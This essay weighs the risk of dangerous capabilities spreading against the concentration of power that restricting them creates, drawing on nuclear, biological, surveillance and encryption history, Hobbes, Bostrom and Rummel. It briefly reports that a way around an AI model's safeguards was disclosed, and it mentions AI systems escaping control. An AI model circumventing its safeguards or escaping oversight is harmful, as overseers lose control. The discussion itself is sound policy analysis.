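# Historical precedents for trading proliferation risk against concentrated power

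## The choice between spread and concentration

Some technologies can do so much damage that governments try to limit who has them. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret from allies as well as enemies during and after the Second World War. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may have nuclear weapons and the other members have promised not to acquire them. At times, governments have also banned private ownership of machine guns, stopped funding certain experiments on viruses, and sought a way to read everyone's encrypted messages.

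If a rule of this kind works, fewer people can misuse the technology. But someone, usually a government, nearly always keeps it and gains an advantage over everyone without it. Political theorists have argued for centuries over whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and in the 2020s AI researchers took up the argument because they expect AI to be both very useful and very dangerous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, such as a terrorist who releases an engineered virus, from "top-down" misuse by governments or corporations that use the technology to entrench themselves. It also warns that a government frightened of terrorists may overcorrect by reserving AI for a trusted minority, and so prepare the way for a totalitarian regime.

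### Terms

A *holder* is any state, company, group or person that has the dangerous capability in question. France, for example, is a holder of nuclear weapons. *Proliferation* is the spread of such a capability to more holders, as when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. People fear proliferation for two different reasons, both listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open questions in AI policy. Rogue or incautious actors could cause artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks, and foreign adversaries could erode the lead of US companies. The second fear is about staying ahead more than safety, but a government that acts on it can easily present its actions as a response to the first.

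*Concentration of power* means that a few actors can impose their will on the rest with little check. A country where one party runs the army, the courts and the press is a familiar example. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours worries about a much stronger version, in which a handful of people who control advanced AI make all the important decisions about the future.

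A *dual-use* technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how, in 2022, researchers altered an AI system built to design non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Dual use is a large part of why restrictions tend to concentrate power. Officials don't want to abolish drug design, so they look for a few people they trust to continue it.

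A *chokepoint* is a scarce input through which someone can control a capability. Enriched uranium is the standard example, because most would-be bomb makers can't produce it without large, conspicuous plants.

Finally, the *state monopoly on force* is a state's claim that it alone may legitimately use physical force in its territory, which the German sociologist Max Weber treated as the defining feature of a state. A police officer with a court order may drag a debtor out of a house, but the creditor may not. The state monopoly is probably the oldest and most widely accepted version of the bargain, and Thomas Hobbes defended something close to it in 1651 as necessary for peace.

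### How a restriction creates power

A *two-tier regime* lets some holders keep a capability and forbids it to everyone else. Suppose a hundred laboratories have a capability and a government then forbids it to all but three. Before the rule, a laboratory that disliked another's terms could do the work itself. Afterwards, ninety-seven have to ask the three, which can refuse, charge what they like, or use the capability against people who can't respond with it themselves. The government also gains power, even if it never touches the technology. It chose the three and can withdraw permission from any of them, and it learns a good deal about the other ninety-seven because it has to inspect them to enforce the rule.

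In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a similar mechanism in global networks. The networks that carry money, goods and information tend to grow a few hubs that are far better connected than anything else. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded. The power a state gets from a hub therefore depends partly on its own laws. This power can also arise without anyone planning it, since companies and banks built these networks to make business cheaper.

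The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an unusually quick example from AI. In April 2026 the company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. It gave access only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. In June it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards on the riskiest functions. Three days later, after Amazon told White House officials about a way around those safeguards, the White House imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone because, according to the forum post *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

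In about two months, control over the capability had passed from a company to a government, and a rule aimed at foreigners had shut out Americans. Other countries learned that Washington could withhold American AI at will. The Stimson Center, a think tank, cites these events in arguing for openness, and it fears that officials will use safety reviews to discipline companies they dislike. It doesn't show that officials had this motive in June, and it grants that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right.

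### The trade in numbers

Some arithmetic helps to show what the choice turns on. The inputs are invented.

Suppose a hundred holders each have an independent 1% chance per year of catastrophic misuse. The chance that a year passes without any misuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one misuse is about 63%. For *n* holders with a yearly chance *p* each, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

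Suppose a government takes the capability from all of them and gives it to one holder, who has a 2% chance per year of turning to tyranny. Over fifty years, the chance of tyranny is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The two results are nearly equal, but one covers a single year and the other covers fifty. Over fifty years, the hundred holders would produce fifty catastrophic misuses on average, assuming that society survives each one. Preferring the hundred holders would then make sense only if a tyranny were nearly 80 times as bad as a misuse, since 50 divided by 0.64 is about 78. If each holder's yearly chance of misuse were 0.01%, though, the expected number of misuses over fifty years would fall to one half, and the single holder would be the worse choice if a tyranny were at least about as bad as one misuse. The comparison depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

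*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It treats the danger as proportional to their number, which is a good approximation to the formula while the total risk is small. To keep the yearly chance of any misuse below 1%, the average member of this group would need a yearly chance below about one in three million.

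The calculation also assumes that the holders act independently, which is probably false. If all hundred would misuse the capability in the same circumstances, say a general war, the chance of at least one misuse in a year falls towards 1%, but all hundred misuses would then happen at once. The calculation may also understate the risk of adding holders. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that when defence against a weapon is hopeless or absurdly expensive, only mutual threats of destruction hold the weapon in check, and that these threats stop working as the number of actors grows. If that is right, adding holders raises the chance that each of them will strike. The calculation also gives the sole holder no chance of an accident or a catastrophic attack of its own, which makes concentration look safer than it is.

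Misuse kills people at a particular time, and survivors can often rebuild, whereas a tyranny does harm for as long as it lasts. If a tyranny has a 2% chance of beginning each year and a 5% chance of ending each year once it has begun, people spend about 29% of the long run under tyranny (2 divided by 7). If tyrannies never end, that share rises to 100%. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to fear that a regime resting on advanced AI would be very hard to end: strikes would achieve nothing once machines did all the work, and AI systems could carry on a dictator's aims after his death. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone, however, would be even more permanent.

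The choice between these two dangers can sometimes be avoided. 80,000 Hours also points out that audits that look for tampering with an AI system's objectives guard against both a human power grab and an AI system that escapes control. It adds that the race to become the sole holder could be dangerous, because rivals who fear permanent defeat take larger risks.

### Seven cases

Governments have struck this bargain, or tried to, in at least seven fields that left a substantial record.

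| Case | Capability under restriction | Who was to go without | Who kept it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy | Bomb designs and the means of making bomb material | All other states, including allies after the war | The United States | Manhattan Project from 1942; Atomic Energy Act 1946, loosened in 1954 |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Nuclear weapons | Treaty members that had not tested one before 1967 | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Treaty opened 1968, in force 1970, extended without limit 1995 |
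| Biological weapons | Germs and toxins as weapons | Everyone, states included | Officially nobody; the Soviet Union in secret | Convention opened 1972, in force 1975; Soviet programme into the early 1990s |
| Dangerous virus research | Experiments that give viruses new properties, such as easier spread between mammals | Laboratories without official approval or funds | Approved laboratories and their government funders | Dispute over bird flu experiments from 2011; US funding pause 2014–2017 |
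| Surveillance after 2001 | Communication out of the state's sight | Terrorism suspects and foreign targets, and many people besides | US intelligence agencies and their partners | Secret programmes from 2001; Section 702 from 2008, lapsed June 2026 |
| Encryption | Messages that no government can read | Foreign buyers, then the general public | Governments with access to the keys | US export limits, eased from 1996; Clipper chip plan 1993–1996 |
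| Private arms | Some or all firearms | Private citizens | Armies and police | US Second Amendment 1791; US federal controls from 1934; Australian buyback 1996 |

The cases are not perfectly parallel. The biological weapons treaty lets no one keep the weapons lawfully, so the power went to whoever cheated. With surveillance, the public lost privacy rather than weapons, as governments gained access to many people's communications to find the few who were planning attacks.

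### Five questions

People who disagree about the bargain usually disagree about one or more of five things, and most of them are matters of fact.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that restriction can work for long in AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she observes that training the very best model costs more each year, but that the cost of matching any given level of performance drops dramatically once someone has reached it. Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful precedent for restriction. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) supports restriction where later defences fail, the harm is large and a targeted measure exists, and it gives nuclear weapons as an example of something that is hard to defend against. According to *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, the test for restriction is whether the dangerous step needs inputs that inspectors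 can see, such as made-to-order DNA, and takes long enough for them to step in.

An effective restriction lowers the danger only if the people who keep the technology are safer than the people denied it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts 15 countries with biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, yet it rates non-state actors such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as the more significant risk. States have more to lose from an attack, but they also have far more money and skill, so an accident in a state programme could do much more harm than a successful attack by a sect.

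Those who keep the capability may also abuse it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* presents the hopeful argument that advanced AI would make a good life for everyone so cheap that slight generosity from a few rulers would be enough. A commenter replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often much stronger than the urge to be kind. 80,000 Hours adds that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded. It considers both concentrated and wide access to AI and concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe", because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

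The calculation with the 5% chance suggests that whether keepers give the power back matters as much as whether they abuse it. Section 702 is the American law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. Congress let it lapse in June 2026, but a court authorises the collection a year at a time, and it can continue until that authorisation runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The authorisation expires in March 2027, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), and by November senior officials were pressing Congress to renew the law before a new majority took its seats.

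The fifth disagreement is over whether wide possession of weapons restrains rulers. The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* thinks it does, and credits guns with bringing about democracy, because once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead, the powerful had to take peasants into account. On this view, being economically useful doesn't protect people, since a slave who mines diamonds is very useful, so ordinary people should want cheap weapons that are hard to defend against. The argument is stronger for rifles than for viruses, because a rebel can point a rifle at a particular official, while a contagious virus threatens the rebel's own neighbours at least as much as the government.

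## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

People who want dangerous capabilities kept in few hands worry about what happens when everyone can hurt everyone else. The classic statement of this worry is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), published after a decade of civil war in England, the execution of the king and rule by Oliver Cromwell's army.

### A common power

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even a weak man can kill a strong one, by stealth or with help, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. He names three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") and glory, which lead people to attack for gain, safety and reputation respectively. Distrust matters most for dangerous capabilities, because it can start a fight between people who would both prefer peace. If a farmer can't tell whether his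 neighbour plans to attack, striking first may be his safest course, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Hobbes calls this condition war even while nobody is fighting, and says it lasts as long as people live without a common power to keep them all in awe.

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that people who love liberty accept a ruler for their own preservation and a more contented life (chapter 17). Joining a large crowd wouldn't protect them if each member followed his own judgement, since they would get in one another's way and a few people acting together could beat them. He later calls the war of each against all "the greatest evill that can happen in this life", and concludes that the sovereign has a duty never to give up any of its essential powers. On this view, whoever holds a dangerous capability should keep it permanently, because handing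 it back would restart the war.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on force and described how states came to hold that monopoly. Feudal vassals paid for their own horses and weapons, which gave them some independence from their lords. Princes gradually took the means of war, administration and finance away from such people, until no official personally owned the money he paid out or the war machines he controlled.

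Writers since Weber have credited the state monopoly on force with a long fall in Europe's homicide rate. A general who doesn't own his army also can't easily leave with it, which helps the case for concentration. But whoever captures the top of such a state gains control of everything at once, as the leaders of the German revolution did in 1918. Weber himself warned of "the diabolic forces lurking in all violence". He thought that a leader who uses force depends on followers who want rewards, and that once in power those followers usually turn into ordinary spoilsmen.

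### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Hobbes was thinking of people who could kill one another one at a time, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers people who could destroy a city. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

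In his main example, Bostrom imagines that material for a nuclear bomb is easy to make, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, expelled students would speculate about the reason, and physicists abroad would discover the method themselves. Confiscating glass and batteries would come too late to save many cities. Even in the optimistic version, Bostrom expects police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possession.

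The hypothesis itself is more careful than the story. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even a very strongly condemned act virtually impossible.
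- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

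Easy bombs are only one of the four kinds of vulnerability he describes.

| Kind | Example | How the damage happens | Would fewer holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few malicious people can each cause mass destruction | Yes |
| Type 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by attacking first | Only if one holder remains, or if something can restrain them all |
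| Type 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do slight damage for ordinary gain | Little |
| Type 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the Earth into another kind of matter | Everyone thinks the technology is safe, and everyone is wrong | Perhaps, if the holders are unusually careful |

The case for keeping a dangerous capability in few hands is straightforward only for weapons that are easy to make. When striking first gives an advantage, the few holders are themselves the danger. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable in the 1960s because both superpowers had acquired weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track, a world with only two nuclear powers might have been very dangerous. Careful holders also make mistakes. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo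 test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

Bostrom then looks for milder remedies and finds none of them sufficient. Stopping research altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and censorship can't prevent rediscovery. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for a material as common as glass. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

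He also estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere between one and ten thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the halved number and the original, and the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%.

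That leaves two remedies strong enough to work in general. One is preventive policing so effective that almost nobody can carry out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance that can stop states from attacking, or from refusing to police their own citizens. For the policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI systems would analyse the feed and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, the scheme would cost less than 1% of world output. He also thinks it would have to exist before the danger appeared, since a blogger might explain the dangerous trick tomorrow and a government can't build such a system in a week.

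Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason for stronger surveillance and governance, and thinks the strength of that reason depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is. He gives no verdict on whether, on balance, anyone should put such measures in place. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often misread him, since he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball turns up.

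He lists many dangers for someone making this case. Despots could use better surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unpopular opinions. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Even an unused system would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism".

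### The unilateralist's curse

Spreading a capability can be dangerous even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can act alone and the result affects everybody.

Suppose several laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish the method. Publishing would do harm, so its true value is set at −1. Each laboratory honestly estimates that value, but with an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* laboratories publishes is therefore 1 − 0.84ⁿ, or about 50% for four laboratories, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

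No laboratory in this example is biased or has bad motives. The outcome depends on whichever laboratory makes the largest mistake in favour of publishing. Removing malicious people would therefore not help here, though it would help with the apocalyptic residual. If publishing is twice as harmful (−2), each laboratory wrongly decides to publish only 2.3% of the time, but the probability that at least one of a hundred laboratories publishes is still 90%.

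In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done it before him. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments had each chosen not to reveal. Its staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

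The curse gives less support to a sole holder than it may seem to. One of the paper's solutions is to let an arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, which in the example brings the chance of a mistake back to 16%. A majority vote among five laboratories would publish by mistake only about 3% of the time, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. The argument therefore supports taking away everyone's power to act alone, and a shared decision does this better than a monopoly. But if all members must agree, one who is too pessimistic can block something good, and the paper cites vetoes in the UN Security Council as a likely example.

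Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American war in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that in the past deference to authority may have held people back too much, so the curse happened to help. The second explanation could well be true of scholars under the medieval Church, but it's less convincing for officials with security clearances, who still have strong reasons to keep quiet.

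### Is any capability that easy and that devastating?

The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands is strongest if some capability is easy to use, devastating and hard to defend against. The main reason to doubt this case is that nobody has found such a capability in thousands of years of invention. Nuclear weapons came closest, but they require scarce materials, and only nine states have them. The sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, but neither killed large numbers of people with them.

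The fact that no invention has yet devastated civilisation should count as some evidence against Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. A defender might say that survivors would always find such a record, because a civilisation that had drawn a "black ball" (a technology that by default devastates whoever invents it) wouldn't be around to look. That is a fair point about extinction, but devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave 85% of people alive to remember it.

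The better reply is that the historical record mostly covers other technologies. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who could build one small, bulky nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive even if many such teams existed. But if these teams could instead release a pathogen that kills billions, only one would need to succeed, and he would expect that to happen within a few years. The history of nuclear weapons doesn't rule this out, because bombs, unlike pathogens, don't copy themselves.

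This makes the premise plausible for engineered pathogens and quite speculative for most other things. It also supports much narrower measures than requiring everyone to wear a camera. Bostrom would start with background checks in certain laboratories and with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order, so that their customers don't need their own machines. Such rules would give those companies some power over biologists and very little over anyone else. He worries that the rules would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

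### Is the keeper safer than everyone else?

The argument also assumes that whoever holds a dangerous capability will behave better than the people denied it. Critics such as George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan fear the holder more, and the political scientist R. J. Rummel counted the people whom governments have killed. Bostrom's own paper also contains plenty of evidence for this objection. In the real history, Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted the US government to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The government built bombs as quickly as it could and dropped them on cities, and the scientists who then wanted international control had little influence.

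More people may also control a dangerous capability than it appears. Bostrom cites Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Defenders can reply that the average official doesn't have to be better than the average citizen. If a million people hold a weapon, the most reckless of them decides whether anyone uses it, and a single government is probably less reckless than that person and generally wants to survive. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It's hard to believe that nobody would have used one if a million randomly chosen people had each had one.

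I think this reply works for mass murder by terrorists but not for oppression, because a government that wants to survive has good reason to spy on its opponents.

 Hobbes would accept that price, because he thought almost any ruler better than war.

Bostrom suggests reducing the danger of concentrated power through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. Like the vote among the five laboratories, this stops any one person from acting alone. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to it, but he leaves open how likely it is in practice. Someone could subvert the project while building it, or another government could copy the system and leave out the safeguards.

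Bostrom also argues that a system designed in calm times might be less dangerous than one a frightened government throws together after losing a city. That is probably right if a city is going to be lost. If no easily made weapon ever appears, people will still have to live with the system, and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle.

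## The case against concentrating dangerous capabilities

Opponents of concentration usually argue that the people who control a dangerous capability have the same faults as everyone else, that people with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and that abuse is hard to stop when the abuser is stronger than everyone else. If all of this is right, a government that takes a weapon from a million citizens may be replacing many dangers that the police could have handled with one that nobody can handle.

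### Keepers are people

Hobbes thought that people who can't trust one another need a common power. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, agreed but didn't trust the common power either. In *Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that people would need no government if they were angels, and that a government would need no controls if angels ran it. Because people aren't angels, a government must be able to control the governed, and something must oblige it to control itself.

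A few days earlier, in *Federalist 47*, Madison had defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many", and whether the holders inherited their power, seized it or won an election. Thomas Jefferson, whom Madison quotes in another of *The Federalist Papers*, made the same complaint about Virginia's legislature and was not reassured that many people shared the power. The same objection applies to proposals to put a dangerous capability under a committee. A majority vote among five laboratories protects the public from one laboratory's mistake, but not from an abuse that would benefit all five.

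Madison wanted to give the people who run each branch the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to do so, rather than rely on their good character. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, he thought a judge would be independent in name only if the legislature could cut the judge's salary at will.

One reply is that this argument supports dividing control over a capability, which can be done without adding holders. Madison was content to let a national government raise an army, although in *Federalist 46* he also counted on armed citizens as a last resort. Britain and the United States have kept large armies for generations without falling under military rule. The US Constitution helps prevent military rule by forbidding Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so generals regularly depend on elected politicians for money.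 Someone who wants few holders can accept Madison's argument, provided that each holder answers to somebody who can stop it.

### What governments have done with unchecked power

R. J. Rummel's *Death By Government* (1994), the most quoted attempt to measure the abuse of power, estimates that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. Battles in the same period killed about 38.5 million. Rummel called such murder *democide*, the intentional killing of unarmed people by officials carrying out government policy. He included deaths from deliberate famine, reckless neglect in labour camps and indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not soldiers who died in combat or civilians who died when an army attacked a military target.

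Rummel based his count on more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. He worked out low, high and middle figures, and added together the middle ones, which he considered prudent. Where he had only a low figure, he sometimes doubled it to get a high one. The top of his range is nearly 360 million.

In *Death by Government*, R. J. Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed 151 million of those deaths to fifteen regimes, including almost 62 million to the Soviet Union, some 35 million to communist China and almost 21 million to Nazi Germany. He attributed about 1% to democracies, mostly enemy civilians whom they bombed in wartime.

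Many scholars distrust these figures. Adding up hundreds of estimates cancels errors only if the errors are random. A hundred estimates of equal size, each typically off by 50% in a random direction, give a total that is typically off by about 5%. But if every source exaggerates by 50%, so does the total. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić argued that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia rest largely on hearsay and on unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. When Rummel objected, Dulić answered in *A Reply to Rummel* that Rummel had avoided the central point about sources, which might well apply to other countries too.

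The genocide scholar Barbara Harff admires Rummel's work but thinks he almost always chose numbers near the highest guesses. He estimated that the Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of Cambodians. Harff at first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million dead, out of about 7 million people, but lowered them to 1.2 to 1.3 million, or about 18%, after seeing a demographic study by the CIA. She also thinks nobody can produce indisputable figures for the whole world, because few murderous governments keep honest records.

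The choice of what to count can matter just as much. On his web page *20th Century Democide*, Rummel later raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths from Mao's famine and 50 million under colonial rule. He had previously excluded the famine deaths but came to consider them an intentional result of policy.

The case against unchecked power would hold even if the totals were far smaller. Harff and Ted Robert Gurr counted no more than 16 million deaths from genocide and political mass murder between the Second World War and the late 1980s. They used a narrower definition and covered about half the period, and Rummel thought their figure far too low. Even by Harff's lower figure, Cambodia lost more than one person in six.

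It's less clear that power caused the killing. Harff calls power a permissive condition: it lets rulers kill but doesn't explain why only some of them do. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989–90 when its military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. Harff cites research finding that governments are especially likely to commit mass murder just after an abrupt change of power, or in a civil war against a strong armed opponent. So weak governments kill too, sometimes because they are weak and frightened, which is a problem for the hope that widely held weapons will restrain rulers.

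Rummel's explanation of why democracies kill fewer people is close to Madison's. Parties, churches, unions, newspapers and government departments have conflicting interests, so it's hard to get enough powerful people to agree on a massacre, or to keep it quiet. But he also found that when democracies killed foreigners, they did it in secret. During the Second World War, the British government told the House of Commons that its bombers were attacking military targets in Germany, although its policy was to bomb workers' homes. Governments tend to be secretive about dangerous capabilities, and a legislature can't check what it doesn't know about. This seems to me the best answer to the point about democracies and their armies, since an army is fairly easy to see.

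### Governments and terrorists

On the face of it, terrorists are a much smaller danger than governments. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which starts in 1970, records roughly 400,000 deaths up to 2017, or a little over 8,000 a year. Rummel's original total is about 1.9 million a year, more than 200 times as many. Even Harff and Gurr's 16 million over some 42 years comes to about 380,000 a year, or 45 times the terrorism figure.

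The comparison isn't entirely fair. Rummel treated rebels and warlords who controlled territory as governments, so his count includes people killed by Chinese warlords between 1917 and 1949. Those warlords flourished because nobody in China had a monopoly on force, and Hobbes would have counted their victims as evidence for his argument. Terrorism is also only a small part of private violence, most of which is ordinary murder.

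More importantly, past terrorists didn't have the weapons that restrictions aim to keep from them. They mostly used guns and explosives, and may have killed relatively few people partly because governments kept worse weapons out of reach. An attack that killed 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would have to happen only about once every 600 years to match the average yearly toll Rummel attributes to governments, or once every 3,000 years to match Harff and Gurr's figures. The twentieth century provides almost no evidence about whether private groups with such weapons would attack that often.

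The historical record also provides little evidence about what a tyrant would do with dangerous capabilities. Governments did most of their killing with guns, camps and hunger, so giving one government sole control of something much more powerful could be worse than its record suggests.

### Costly weapons and cheap ones

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the bomb was to make. He argued that, with some exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. The musket was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere, which in his view made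 the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for their independence.

Only three or four countries had the industry to build atomic bombs, so Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them. They would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another, and would use or threaten to use it only against people who couldn't retaliate. He thought this more likely than a war that ended civilisation, and feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

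Orwell was right that the holders would avoid bombing one another. But, as the Los Angeles Times (2013) pointed out, he didn't consider what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it fell apart in 1991, but they were no use against Lithuanians who wanted to leave. Dozens of colonies also won independence in the decades after he wrote. An atomic bomb can deter an invader, but a ruler can hardly drop one on his own capital. Tanks and secret police are much better for suppressing opponents at home. A costly weapon probably favours despotism mainly when its owner can aim it at particular opponents.

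Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might equally have plunged everyone back into barbarism. His defence of cheap weapons was about rifles and does not extend to weapons that can destroy cities.

### A tyranny with no rivals

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended, and whether a future one would have to. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Caplan thinks Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did. The Soviet and Chinese regimes were most secure when they performed worst, and nobody overthrew Stalin or Mao while millions starved. Both countries became milder later because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing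 lives and wealth.

Caplan argues that those leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in free countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning, falls behind, and may eventually be weak enough for a neighbour to overthrow. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no better country to envy and no rival to keep up with, so their government could stagnate indefinitely.

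Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. He admits that these are guesses. They are consistent only if he thinks the chance of the world uniting under one government is at most about 20%, since 25% of 20% is already 5%.

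Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was what it became afterwards, with no free country left outside it. A reader of his earlier summary on Econlib (2005) argued that a planned world democracy with divided powers would be safer, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another reader answered that officials already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Both points seem right, and nobody has data on which matters more.

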